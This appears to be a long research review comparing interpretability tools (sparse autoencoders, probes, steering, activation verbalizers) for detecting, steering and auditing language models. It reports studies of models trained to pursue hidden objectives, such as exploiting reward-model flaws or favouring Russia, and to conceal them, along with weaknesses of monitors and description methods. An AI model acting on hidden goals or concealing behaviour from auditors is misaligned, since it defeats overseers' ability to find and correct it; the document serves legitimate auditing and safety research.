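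They also used latents to find faults in two datasets, but later found that logistic regression could expose the same faults. One latent appeared to show that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled many ungrammatical sentences as correct, and a majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. Another latent led them to notice that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI text ended with a full stop more often. The grammar latent was about as accurate as logistic regression overall, but more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

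Kantamneni and Engels, the lead researchers, titled an early post about the project "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later changed the title and added a note that their results were now "substantially more negative". In a second post, they say SAEs still made dataset problems considerably easier to find, because ready-made tools let anyone look up a latent's label. They also suspect that their simpler method would miss a giveaway if it were only the second or third most important clue.

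### The strengths and limits of linear probes

The linear probe, which repeatedly performed best, is itself a white-box method. It can use any direction in the activation and combine many weak signals, whereas an SAE probe is limited to the directions in its dictionary, which were learned to reconstruct activations in general.

It is less clear that probes beat black-box methods at detection. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on hundreds of concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.940, and a language model that read the text and rated how strongly the concept was present scored 0.929. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, because a language model had written the test passages and its word choice often revealed the concept. The test was therefore too easy to separate good methods clearly. When accuracy is this close,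 the best argument for a probe is that it avoids running a second model on every message.

Probes also need labelled examples. Researchers can collect these for harmful requests, but collecting them for deception by a future model is much harder because nobody has a large set of confirmed cases.

Even with good labels, a probe may detect only something that correlates with the intended concept. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar datasets. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

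This seems to contradict DeepMind's AUROC of 0.999. DeepMind's training data may explain the difference, because it included harmless requests that contained alarming text, and a probe couldn't do well on those examples by reacting to alarming words. The two studies also used different measures. AUROC depends only on the order in which a probe ranks prompts, whereas accuracy also depends on the cut-off. If every prompt in a new dataset scores lower than the training prompts did, a probe could rank them perfectly and still put all the harmful ones below the cut-off. A developer who wants an alarm has to choose a cut-off in advance, so the accuracy figures are closer to what the developer would experience.

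### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* also tested whether methods could change what a model writes. Each concept came with ordinary instructions, such as a request for advice, and the method had to make the model bring the concept into its answer. Another language model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

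score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A method that made the model talk about nothing except the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score badly.

The table gives averages across two layers in each of the two models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
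| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won, and its lead was larger on the larger model. On Gemma 2 2B it scored about 0.7, only slightly ahead of ReFT-r1 at one of the two layers. On Gemma 2 9B it scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 reached 0.63 at best. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so the gap may be wider for current frontier models. Potts, who has defended the field against its critics, co-wrote the paper, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of a hostile critic.

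Good detection did not lead to good steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering with them slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the amount of some concept plus an unrelated signal, and the second is the unrelated signal alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), and it reads the concept perfectly. But the model stores the concept along (1, 0), so steering along the probe's direction also changes the unrelated signal. Subtracting the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it would find (1, 0), as long as the unrelated signal is equally strong in both groups.

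Prompting is the right comparison for an engineer who could write a prompt instead, although it can seem unfair because developers train chat models to obey prompts. *AxBench* doesn't test steering where it might be most useful, when a user is trying to persuade the model to ignore its instructions. Wu and colleagues mention the vulnerability of prompts to such users as a reason to want other methods.

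### Choosing better latents

Poor labels could explain some of the SAEs' low scores. The concepts in *AxBench* came from automatically written descriptions of latents, which often describe a particular word and miss anything more abstract. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labels written by people instead. On the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The researchers looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, and kept the 50 best matches.

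Latents from several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though prompting still did better. In *AxBench*, LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on this model and SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19. The new steering result is the clearest from 2026 in favour of SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen call it a partial rebuttal.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA's score comes from the original *AxBench* concepts, while the new scores come from simple, popular topics that already had a well-matched latent. Prompting also scored higher on those topics, which suggests that they were easier. The study shows that an SAE can steer well towards concepts that have a well-matched latent, but not that an engineer with a particular concept in mind will find one.

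When the researchers looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer, latents nearly matched prompts, so most of the remaining gap must come from answers that were less fluent or followed the instruction less well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and doubt that it suits real products. They think it is more useful for checking labels, because a latent that makes a model write about baseball is probably related to baseball.

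If labels matter this much, SAEs with more interpretable latents might be expected to steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs of five designs, trained on three language models. They measured interpretability by the accuracy of the latents' automatic labels. Then they compared the SAEs two at a time and calculated Kendall's coefficient, which, if there are no ties, is

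τ = (pairs in which the more interpretable SAE steers better − pairs in which it steers worse) / all pairs

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest for the SAEs with the fewest active latents and roughly absent for those with the most.

The team then kept only latents that strongly affect the model's output, which it identified by amplifying one latent at a time and measuring how much the probability of the most likely next token changed. Selecting these latents roughly doubled the average steering scores, for instance from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Among the selected latents, the coefficient fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of that fall may be noise, because the new scores are based on fewer latents and the team kept whichever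 group steered best for each SAE.

Wang, Hu and colleagues say their selection method improves steering by 52.52% over the best earlier one. That figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, since the new method raised scores by an average of about 128% over no selection and the old one by about 75%. In the paper's table of scores, the new method beats the old one by 13% to 41%, depending on the model.

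A clear label is therefore a poor guide to whether a latent will be useful for steering, and the latents that steer best may not be easy to describe.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers may also want to remove knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this by suppressing latents related to biology. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For the first-generation Gemma 2B, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

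One latent fired on text about evolution and natural selection. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer to a related question with a probability above 99%. Forcing it to about −20 wherever it fired made the model give a wrong answer with similarly high probability. The model then failed on 19 of the 24 orders of the answer choices, while guessing would fail on about 18. A latent is never negative in ordinary use, so the intervention put the model into a state it would not normally reach.

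The researchers also tested whether the latent's own direction mattered by pushing along a random latent's direction whenever a biology latent fired. This worked much less well than using the biology latents' own directions in Gemma 2 2B, but just as well in the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the SAE may have served mainly to detect biology, and almost any large disturbance may then have been enough to spoil the answer.

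The rival method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on other text. Suppressing 10 to 20 latents in Gemma 2 2B removed about as much knowledge as RMU did. Suppression caused more errors than RMU on unrelated questions about subjects such as history and geography, but did less harm to the model's predictions on web text. After RMU, the older model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, which looks more like a general failure to answer multiple-choice questions than a loss of some biology knowledge.

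Farrell and colleagues conclude that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would need to improve a lot. Their method also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it could protect only a model that people use through a company's servers. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a version of the approach.

### Where sparse autoencoders came out ahead

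The success that these sceptical studies most often acknowledge is from Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who used SAE latents to stop a model from putting regular expressions (compact codes for matching patterns in text) into the programs it wrote. Wu and colleagues describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning no alternative did better on one measure without doing worse on another.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thinks the SAE succeeded because good examples that isolate the behaviour were hard to get, which hurt supervised probes, and because its latents allowed finer steering with fewer side effects. He has long argued that interpretability will be most useful where researchers can't collect good labelled data. He was a little surprised that this task qualified, and guessed that someone skilled at generating artificial examples could train a probe that beats the SAE. Arthur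 Conmy, who worked on both the unlearning study and DeepMind's experiment, asked whether an even simpler method would work, in which a program checks the output every 100 tokens or so and, if it finds a regular expression, goes back and inserts a comment telling the model not to use one.

Smith and colleagues consider the task somewhat niche, because a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE probably finds easy to learn.

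Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, objects that most tests use clean labels and data much like the training data, and so may underestimate SAEs in real use. The objection doesn't apply well to the two largest probing studies, which both included data unlike the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested bad labels, but they made them by flipping labels at random, whereas human labellers tend to make more systematic mistakes. In the grammar dataset, which contained real labelling mistakes, a single latent beat the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences.

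## Can descriptions of activations in plain language be trusted?

A linear probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, and a sparse autoencoder latent needs a label before anyone can use it. Activation verbalizers avoid both problems by describing activations in sentences, but a fluent description is easy to believe even when it is inaccurate.

### From questions to free descriptions

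In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model and prompts the model to explain it. In LatentQA, from the same year, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about activations. They used conversations with a known instruction, such as one telling the assistant to discuss quantum mechanics, so they knew the right answers. Karvonen and colleagues later added other training tasks, such as predicting the surrounding text, and called the resulting models activation oracles.

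Oracles can learn only from cases where researchers already know what an activation contains. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. If someone asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle may guess yes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a motive involving memorable brand names.

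### The round trip

The same team's Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, needs neither questions nor known answers. It works in three steps:

1. Run the target model on some text and save the activation *h* at one token, from one middle-to-late layer. Rescale it to length 1.
2. Give *h* to the verbalizer, a full copy of the target model, in place of one word of a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets, *z*.
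3. Give *z* to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer *h* came from. It produces a guess at the original activation, AR(*z*).

Training adjusts both copies to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer has to learn by trial and error because its output is a choice of words. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that helped the reconstructor rebuild the activation more closely. A penalty keeps its wording close to its original style.

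The loss doesn't require readable English. When both models started as plain copies, the verbalizer produced nonsense, and some early runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved. The team therefore added an initial supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict the next word. The team trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. So the verbalizer starts by imitating guesses that Claude made without seeing any activations.

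After the supervised stage, NLAs typically explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished NLAs explain 60–80%. For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage raised the figure from 38% to 71% and took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs (about 576 GPU-hours). A trained NLA writes about 500 tokens per description, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. The team considers transcripts of about that length the longest that are practical.

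### What reconstruction rewards

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a hypothetical description with two parts: an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. A safety team would care about the second part, but the first part alone might be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the description would score just as well if the second part were removed or replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

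Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer, being a full language model, can infer more than the activation contains, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which words. A linear probe is much less able to add information of its own, because it only computes a weighted sum.

Training can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that for activations of length 1, the lowest average error a reconstructor can reach from a description is

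2 − 2‖μ‖

where *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out east and west halves the possibilities. But north and south average to zero, so the error stays at 2, exactly as it would with no description.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the initial descriptions matter by training two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. For one of them, they told Claude to make every statement in its initial descriptions false. Another copy of Claude then judged how many of the finished verbalizers' claims were true of the text.

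| Initial descriptions | Variance explained after training | True claims before the second stage | True claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, though one produced ten times as many true claims as the other. Training did remove useless wording. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial description, the sentence disappeared within the first eighth of the second stage. False claims remained, presumably because some of them still helped the reconstructor.

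This may be partly because Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, even when told to make things up. An NLA trained only on the snippet about the end of the text still explained 67% of the variance. Both verbalizers came from a small model and a small dataset, so a larger NLA could probably make true claims at a higher rate. But the comparison between them is a strong reason not to treat the reconstruction score as a measure of truth.

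*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in descriptions by replacing each with a false one and reconstructing the activation from the edited text. Across 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen verbalizer, the replacement made reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2%. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect the activation, because in a control, the test caught only 28% of cases where the activation did contain the topic. If the test missed real cases at the same rate among the 1,517 claims, the true share would still be under 10%.

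In all five standard training runs on artificial data where Dingeto knew every fact, the verbalizer and reconstructor also developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. Released NLAs show little sign of this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled them or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, though translation would probably have disrupted a private code.

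Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to choose between rival descriptions of the same activation. It ranked the verbalizer's own description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the original above a copy with one false claim edited in only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test also assumed that the original description was true. If it already contained several false claims, one more may have made little difference.

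### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check each against the text. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

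Lek and colleagues found even higher error rates in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. Yet a language model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. Both results can hold because a wrong detail can still convey the right topic. If a description names the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, the reader still learns that the passage is about Korean history.

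A claim counted as "unsupported" can still be true. If a model was planning to end a line with "rabbit" and a description correctly included that plan, a judge comparing the description with the text so far would find no support for it. The figures measure how well descriptions match the text, and nobody has a comparable figure for claims about the model's reasoning. The error rate on checkable claims is a reason for caution about the rest, but the error rate on uncheckable claims could be higher or lower.

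More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. This surprised them, because deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller models, errors rose as reconstruction improved. They then changed the reward to account for the whole range of activations that fit a description. On Gemma 3 12B, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 77.8% to 60.8%, still a majority, and the descriptions remained about as useful for prediction.

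### Checking descriptions by other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to generate hypotheses, and they checked their own main examples in other ways. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit", which the model had not yet written. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions. They added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model's new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

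This shows that the edited words corresponded to something that affects the output. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because adding a "mouse" direction could just make that word more likely. In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked by promoting them directly.

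The team concludes that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the added direction might instead act like a new instruction, which would change the answer regardless of what the original activation represented. Small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the team couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

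A more convincing case is one in which a faulty calculator tool returned 492 instead of 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which don't use the verbalizer, showed the same thing. Descriptions also led the team to a fault in Claude Opus 4.6's training data, which could be confirmed by looking at the data.

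Claims about whether a model suspects a test are harder to check, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Anthropic reports that descriptions indicated this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on its website. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower measured suspicion, and steering the model towards or away from test awareness raised or lowered it as expected. So the descriptions track a difference between tests and ordinary use. That difference could be a belief about being tested, but an activation that only registered artificial-looking prompts would probably produce the same pattern.

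A cleaner test uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on the original models to twelve of these altered copies, and the descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions. A verbalizer can't do this by copying nearby text, though it might infer the word from the hints. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, described the difference between the altered and original models' activations and recovered the word for most of the altered models. Subtraction should cancel much of what the two models share, so this is better evidence that the information came from the fine-tuning.

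### Influence without its effect

A description can correctly name an influence on a model without revealing whether it changed the model's answer. Sood tested this in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, using two of the smaller released NLAs, one for Qwen and one for Gemma. Each target model answered opinion questions twice, once normally and once with an influence in the prompt, such as a stranger's opinion or a claim that most people had picked option C. A trial counted as "swayed" if the answer changed to the suggested option.

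The verbalizer described the activation at the last token of the influenced prompt, just before the model answered. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the descriptions. On survey questions, it identified the direction of the influence with an AUROC of at least 0.81 where this was measurable, and the model's coming answer with at least 0.98. It was much worse at identifying swayed trials, where guessing would score 0.5:

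| Influence | Description | Answer alone | Linear probe on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's opinion | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| What most people chose | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The descriptions were no more useful here than the answer alone, though the probe's scores show that the activations contained at least some of the missing information. Comparing the probe and the verbalizer as monitoring tools isn't fair, because Sood trained the probe on exactly this question and gave the verbalizer no question. A classifier that uses only words and word pairs could also miss a point that a careful reader would catch.

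Sood suspects that training never rewarded verbalizers for reporting the link between an influence and the model's answer. To test this, Sood added a sentence to 200 descriptions saying either that the user's opinion had swayed the model or that it hadn't. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, which fits the explanation. But the 200 descriptions came from a different set of questions, on which the classifier had detected swayed trials fairly well (0.83 to 0.92), so the result can't fully explain the failure on the survey questions.

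The audit also raises doubts about using language models to grade descriptions. Sood gave a language-model judge pairs of descriptions, one of each pair from a swayed trial, and planted an otherwise unused word in every swayed description. That word was enough to identify every swayed trial, but the judge got only 43% of pairs right for one NLA and 70.5% for the other. Lek and colleagues, Zhang and Turner, and Anthropic also relied on language-model judges, but for the easier tasks of comparing explicit claims with a text or finding explicit references to testing. Anthropic's grader for test awareness agreed with human graders 97% of the time. These studies' figures are probably usable, but small differences between studies may come from the judges.

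### When a description becomes evidence

A description is only a hypothesis until it passes a test that could have shown it to be wrong and that doesn't depend on the verbalizer. The right test depends on what the description claims.

| Claim in a description | Check |
|---|---|
| The text mentions a Korean king | Read the text |
| The model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" | Change the relevant activation and see whether the rhyme changes |
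| A stranger's opinion changed the answer | Remove the opinion and ask again |
| The model is pursuing a hidden goal | No direct check on an ordinary model |

To decide in which trials a stranger's opinion had swayed the model, Sood used a check that needs no access to the model's internals. A description of the activations could still help by suggesting which part of a long prompt to remove.

Looking for recurring themes, as Anthropic advises, is a sensible way to choose which claims to investigate, since claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. But repetition is not an independent check, because the same verbalizer reads similar activations at neighbouring tokens and can repeat a mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests editing a doubtful claim and rebuilding the activation from the edited description. If the rebuilt activation doesn't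 change, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

This may not be enough for hidden goals, the most useful application, because nobody knows the model's true goal. Dingeto proposes training the target model so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations, then checking descriptions against the probes. On a small model, the probes still caught false claims after an adversary had edited descriptions to keep the reconstruction score high. The method works only for facts developers chose in advance, so it would not confirm a goal nobody had thought of.

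The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence. When Anthropic measured test awareness, it described the activations at only 50 tokens of each response. In its blackmail test, this missed suspicions that the model had written openly. Each NLA also reads only one layer, and an NLA trained at the wrong layer can miss a concept that another finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor, even if other white-box methods can detect it.

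## Can the methods uncover problems nobody specified?

To train a probe for a hidden goal, researchers must first guess what the goal is. Defenders of white-box methods often say the main advantage of these methods is finding problems nobody specified, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a verbalizer produces candidate concepts without needing a target.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) attribute the mixed record of SAEs to whether researchers already know which concept they are looking for. SAEs lost to simpler methods when researchers specified a concept and tried to detect it, steer a model towards it or remove it from a model. They did better when researchers needed to find the concept, as when asking what makes a headline popular or what a model represents while adding two numbers.

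This division is plausible because probes and prompts work well once someone has named a concept, but a probe can't list unnamed ones.

Peng and colleagues also point out that researchers can check a discovery without the SAE. If a latent suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks, researchers can label headlines for surprise directly and count the clicks. A latent can therefore suggest a good hypothesis even if it misses some surprising headlines and would be a poor detector of them.

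Later checks remove wrong suggestions but can't add missing ones, so if the dictionary has no latent for deception, researchers get no hypothesis about deception to test. Missing a pattern is tolerable in a study of headlines, but in a safety audit the missed pattern may be the one that matters. "Unknown" in this argument means only that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question. The concept itself may be a familiar one, such as surprise.

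### Forty-five hypotheses out of sixty

The best evidence for discovery comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They start with texts that each have a known outcome, such as headlines and their click rates, and look for concepts that predict it:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text, and train a small SAE on the embeddings.
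2. Predict the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that leaves only 20 of them in use.
3. Show GPT-4o texts that activate a latent strongly and weakly, and ask for a concept that separates them. Repeat this, and keep the label that best predicts when the latent is active.

Each label is then a hypothesis. The label has to be accurate for this to work, and Movva and colleagues prove how accurate. Let *S* be the gap in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without something. Then

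S(labelled concept) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − m) / (share of texts without it)

Here *m* is the smaller of two rates: how often the latent fires when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the latent fires. The denominator is the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the latent does not fire, whichever is smaller. Suppose a latent has a gap of 0.26 and both it and the concept occur in 5% of texts. If *m* is 0.9, then δ is about 0.11, and the concept must have a gap of at least 0.15. If *m* is 0.7, δ is larger than the latent's gap, and the formula no longer guarantees that the concept has a gap.

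To test the hypotheses, GPT-4o-mini marked which new texts contained each concept. A hypothesis passed if it helped predict the outcome even after the analysis accounted for the other 19.

| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Passed, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam (labels units in a network trained to predict the outcome) | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
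| BERTopic (groups texts by topic) | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model for hypotheses) | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Luck can't explain these results, since if all 60 hypotheses were false, an average of only 0.15 would pass the significance threshold. Some of the 15 that failed may be true but redundant, because the test penalises overlap. On the speeches, the method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with 15 hours and $69.92 for NLParam.

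Some of the findings were new, too. In a longer run on the speeches, 33 of 100 hypotheses passed, and 28 of those still helped predict the speaker's party after the analysis accounted for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. The earlier study found that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, while the SAE produced the easier-to-interpret hypothesis that they criticised the oil industry.

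This is strong evidence that SAEs are useful for analysing text, but only indirect evidence about interpretability. The findings are about readers and politicians, and would be just as true if the latents had nothing to do with how the embedding model works.

The same is true when the texts come from chatbots. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a 45.6-point gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5 in how often their answers include a request for more detail. Nobody planted this difference, so it is a real discovery about released models. But the SAE was applied only to the answers, so the method treats Grok-4 and GPT-5 as black boxes. Peng and colleagues cite a more worrying discovery of this kind, that toxic answers were often rated above the alternatives in data that developers use to teach models what people prefer.

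### A model with a secret objective

Researchers can test whether auditors can find a problem inside a model by planting one and hiding it from them. Marks and others at Anthropic ran such a test, called an auditing game, in March 2025. Their model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters.

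Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired this objective. It first trained on invented documents about a non-existent University of Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them while concealing this. An auditor can fairly easily notice the model adding chocolate to recipes, but has to work out the motive that connects this to the missing medical advice.

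Four teams investigated the model without knowing its secret, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because earlier successes at this task, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, depended heavily on access to the training data. An auditor who can search those data can find the fake study itself.

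People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic introduced AI agents that can. An agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of winning, would produce at least one win about 43% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the gain. Anthropic had also developed the agents on this game, which may have inflated both figures.

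Anthropic found that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. However, the agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data.

Their own test, published in 2026, avoided this by using only generic text to train an SAE and a Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data, whereas the SAE didn't reliably help in any set-up. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, and found that they described the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases". The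 SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the quirks.

This is the clearest success for a white-box method on an auditing task, though the team had help that an ordinary auditor would lack. It placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Output from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. The team also added a clause to the grading rules crediting evidence from a model's internals, which it thought the old rules undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it favours the method being tested.

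The NLA also added nothing when agents had only the pretraining documents to search, since they often found the fake study almost immediately. They did worse with the full training data because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and looked mainly there. An NLA is therefore most useful to an auditor who has the model but not its training data, or who doesn't know where in the data to look.

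### Fifty-six models to audit

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. One model praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

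Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained every model to stop confessing, using one of two methods. The gentler method gives the model examples of evasive answers to imitate, and the stricter one, KTO, also penalises confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method. They report that before the concealment training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

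The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with its target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. Each configuration had 16 attempts at every model, or 896 attempts in all. The agent submitted ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Ten guesses is generous, so the comparisons between tools are more informative than the success rates.

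| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

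The three leading tools are all black-box. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. None of them helped the agent until a second model generated a varied batch of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

The other white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, a second kind of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into predicted words. How well the white-box tools did depended on how the team had trained the target:

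| Behaviour planted with | Concealment training | White-box average, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 6.7 points higher |
| Conversations | Imitation | Within 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Averaged over all 56 models, the agent did about as well with the five white-box tools as with none. Steering towards honesty lowered the average considerably. The other four tools averaged about 38 or 39%, slightly better than chat alone.

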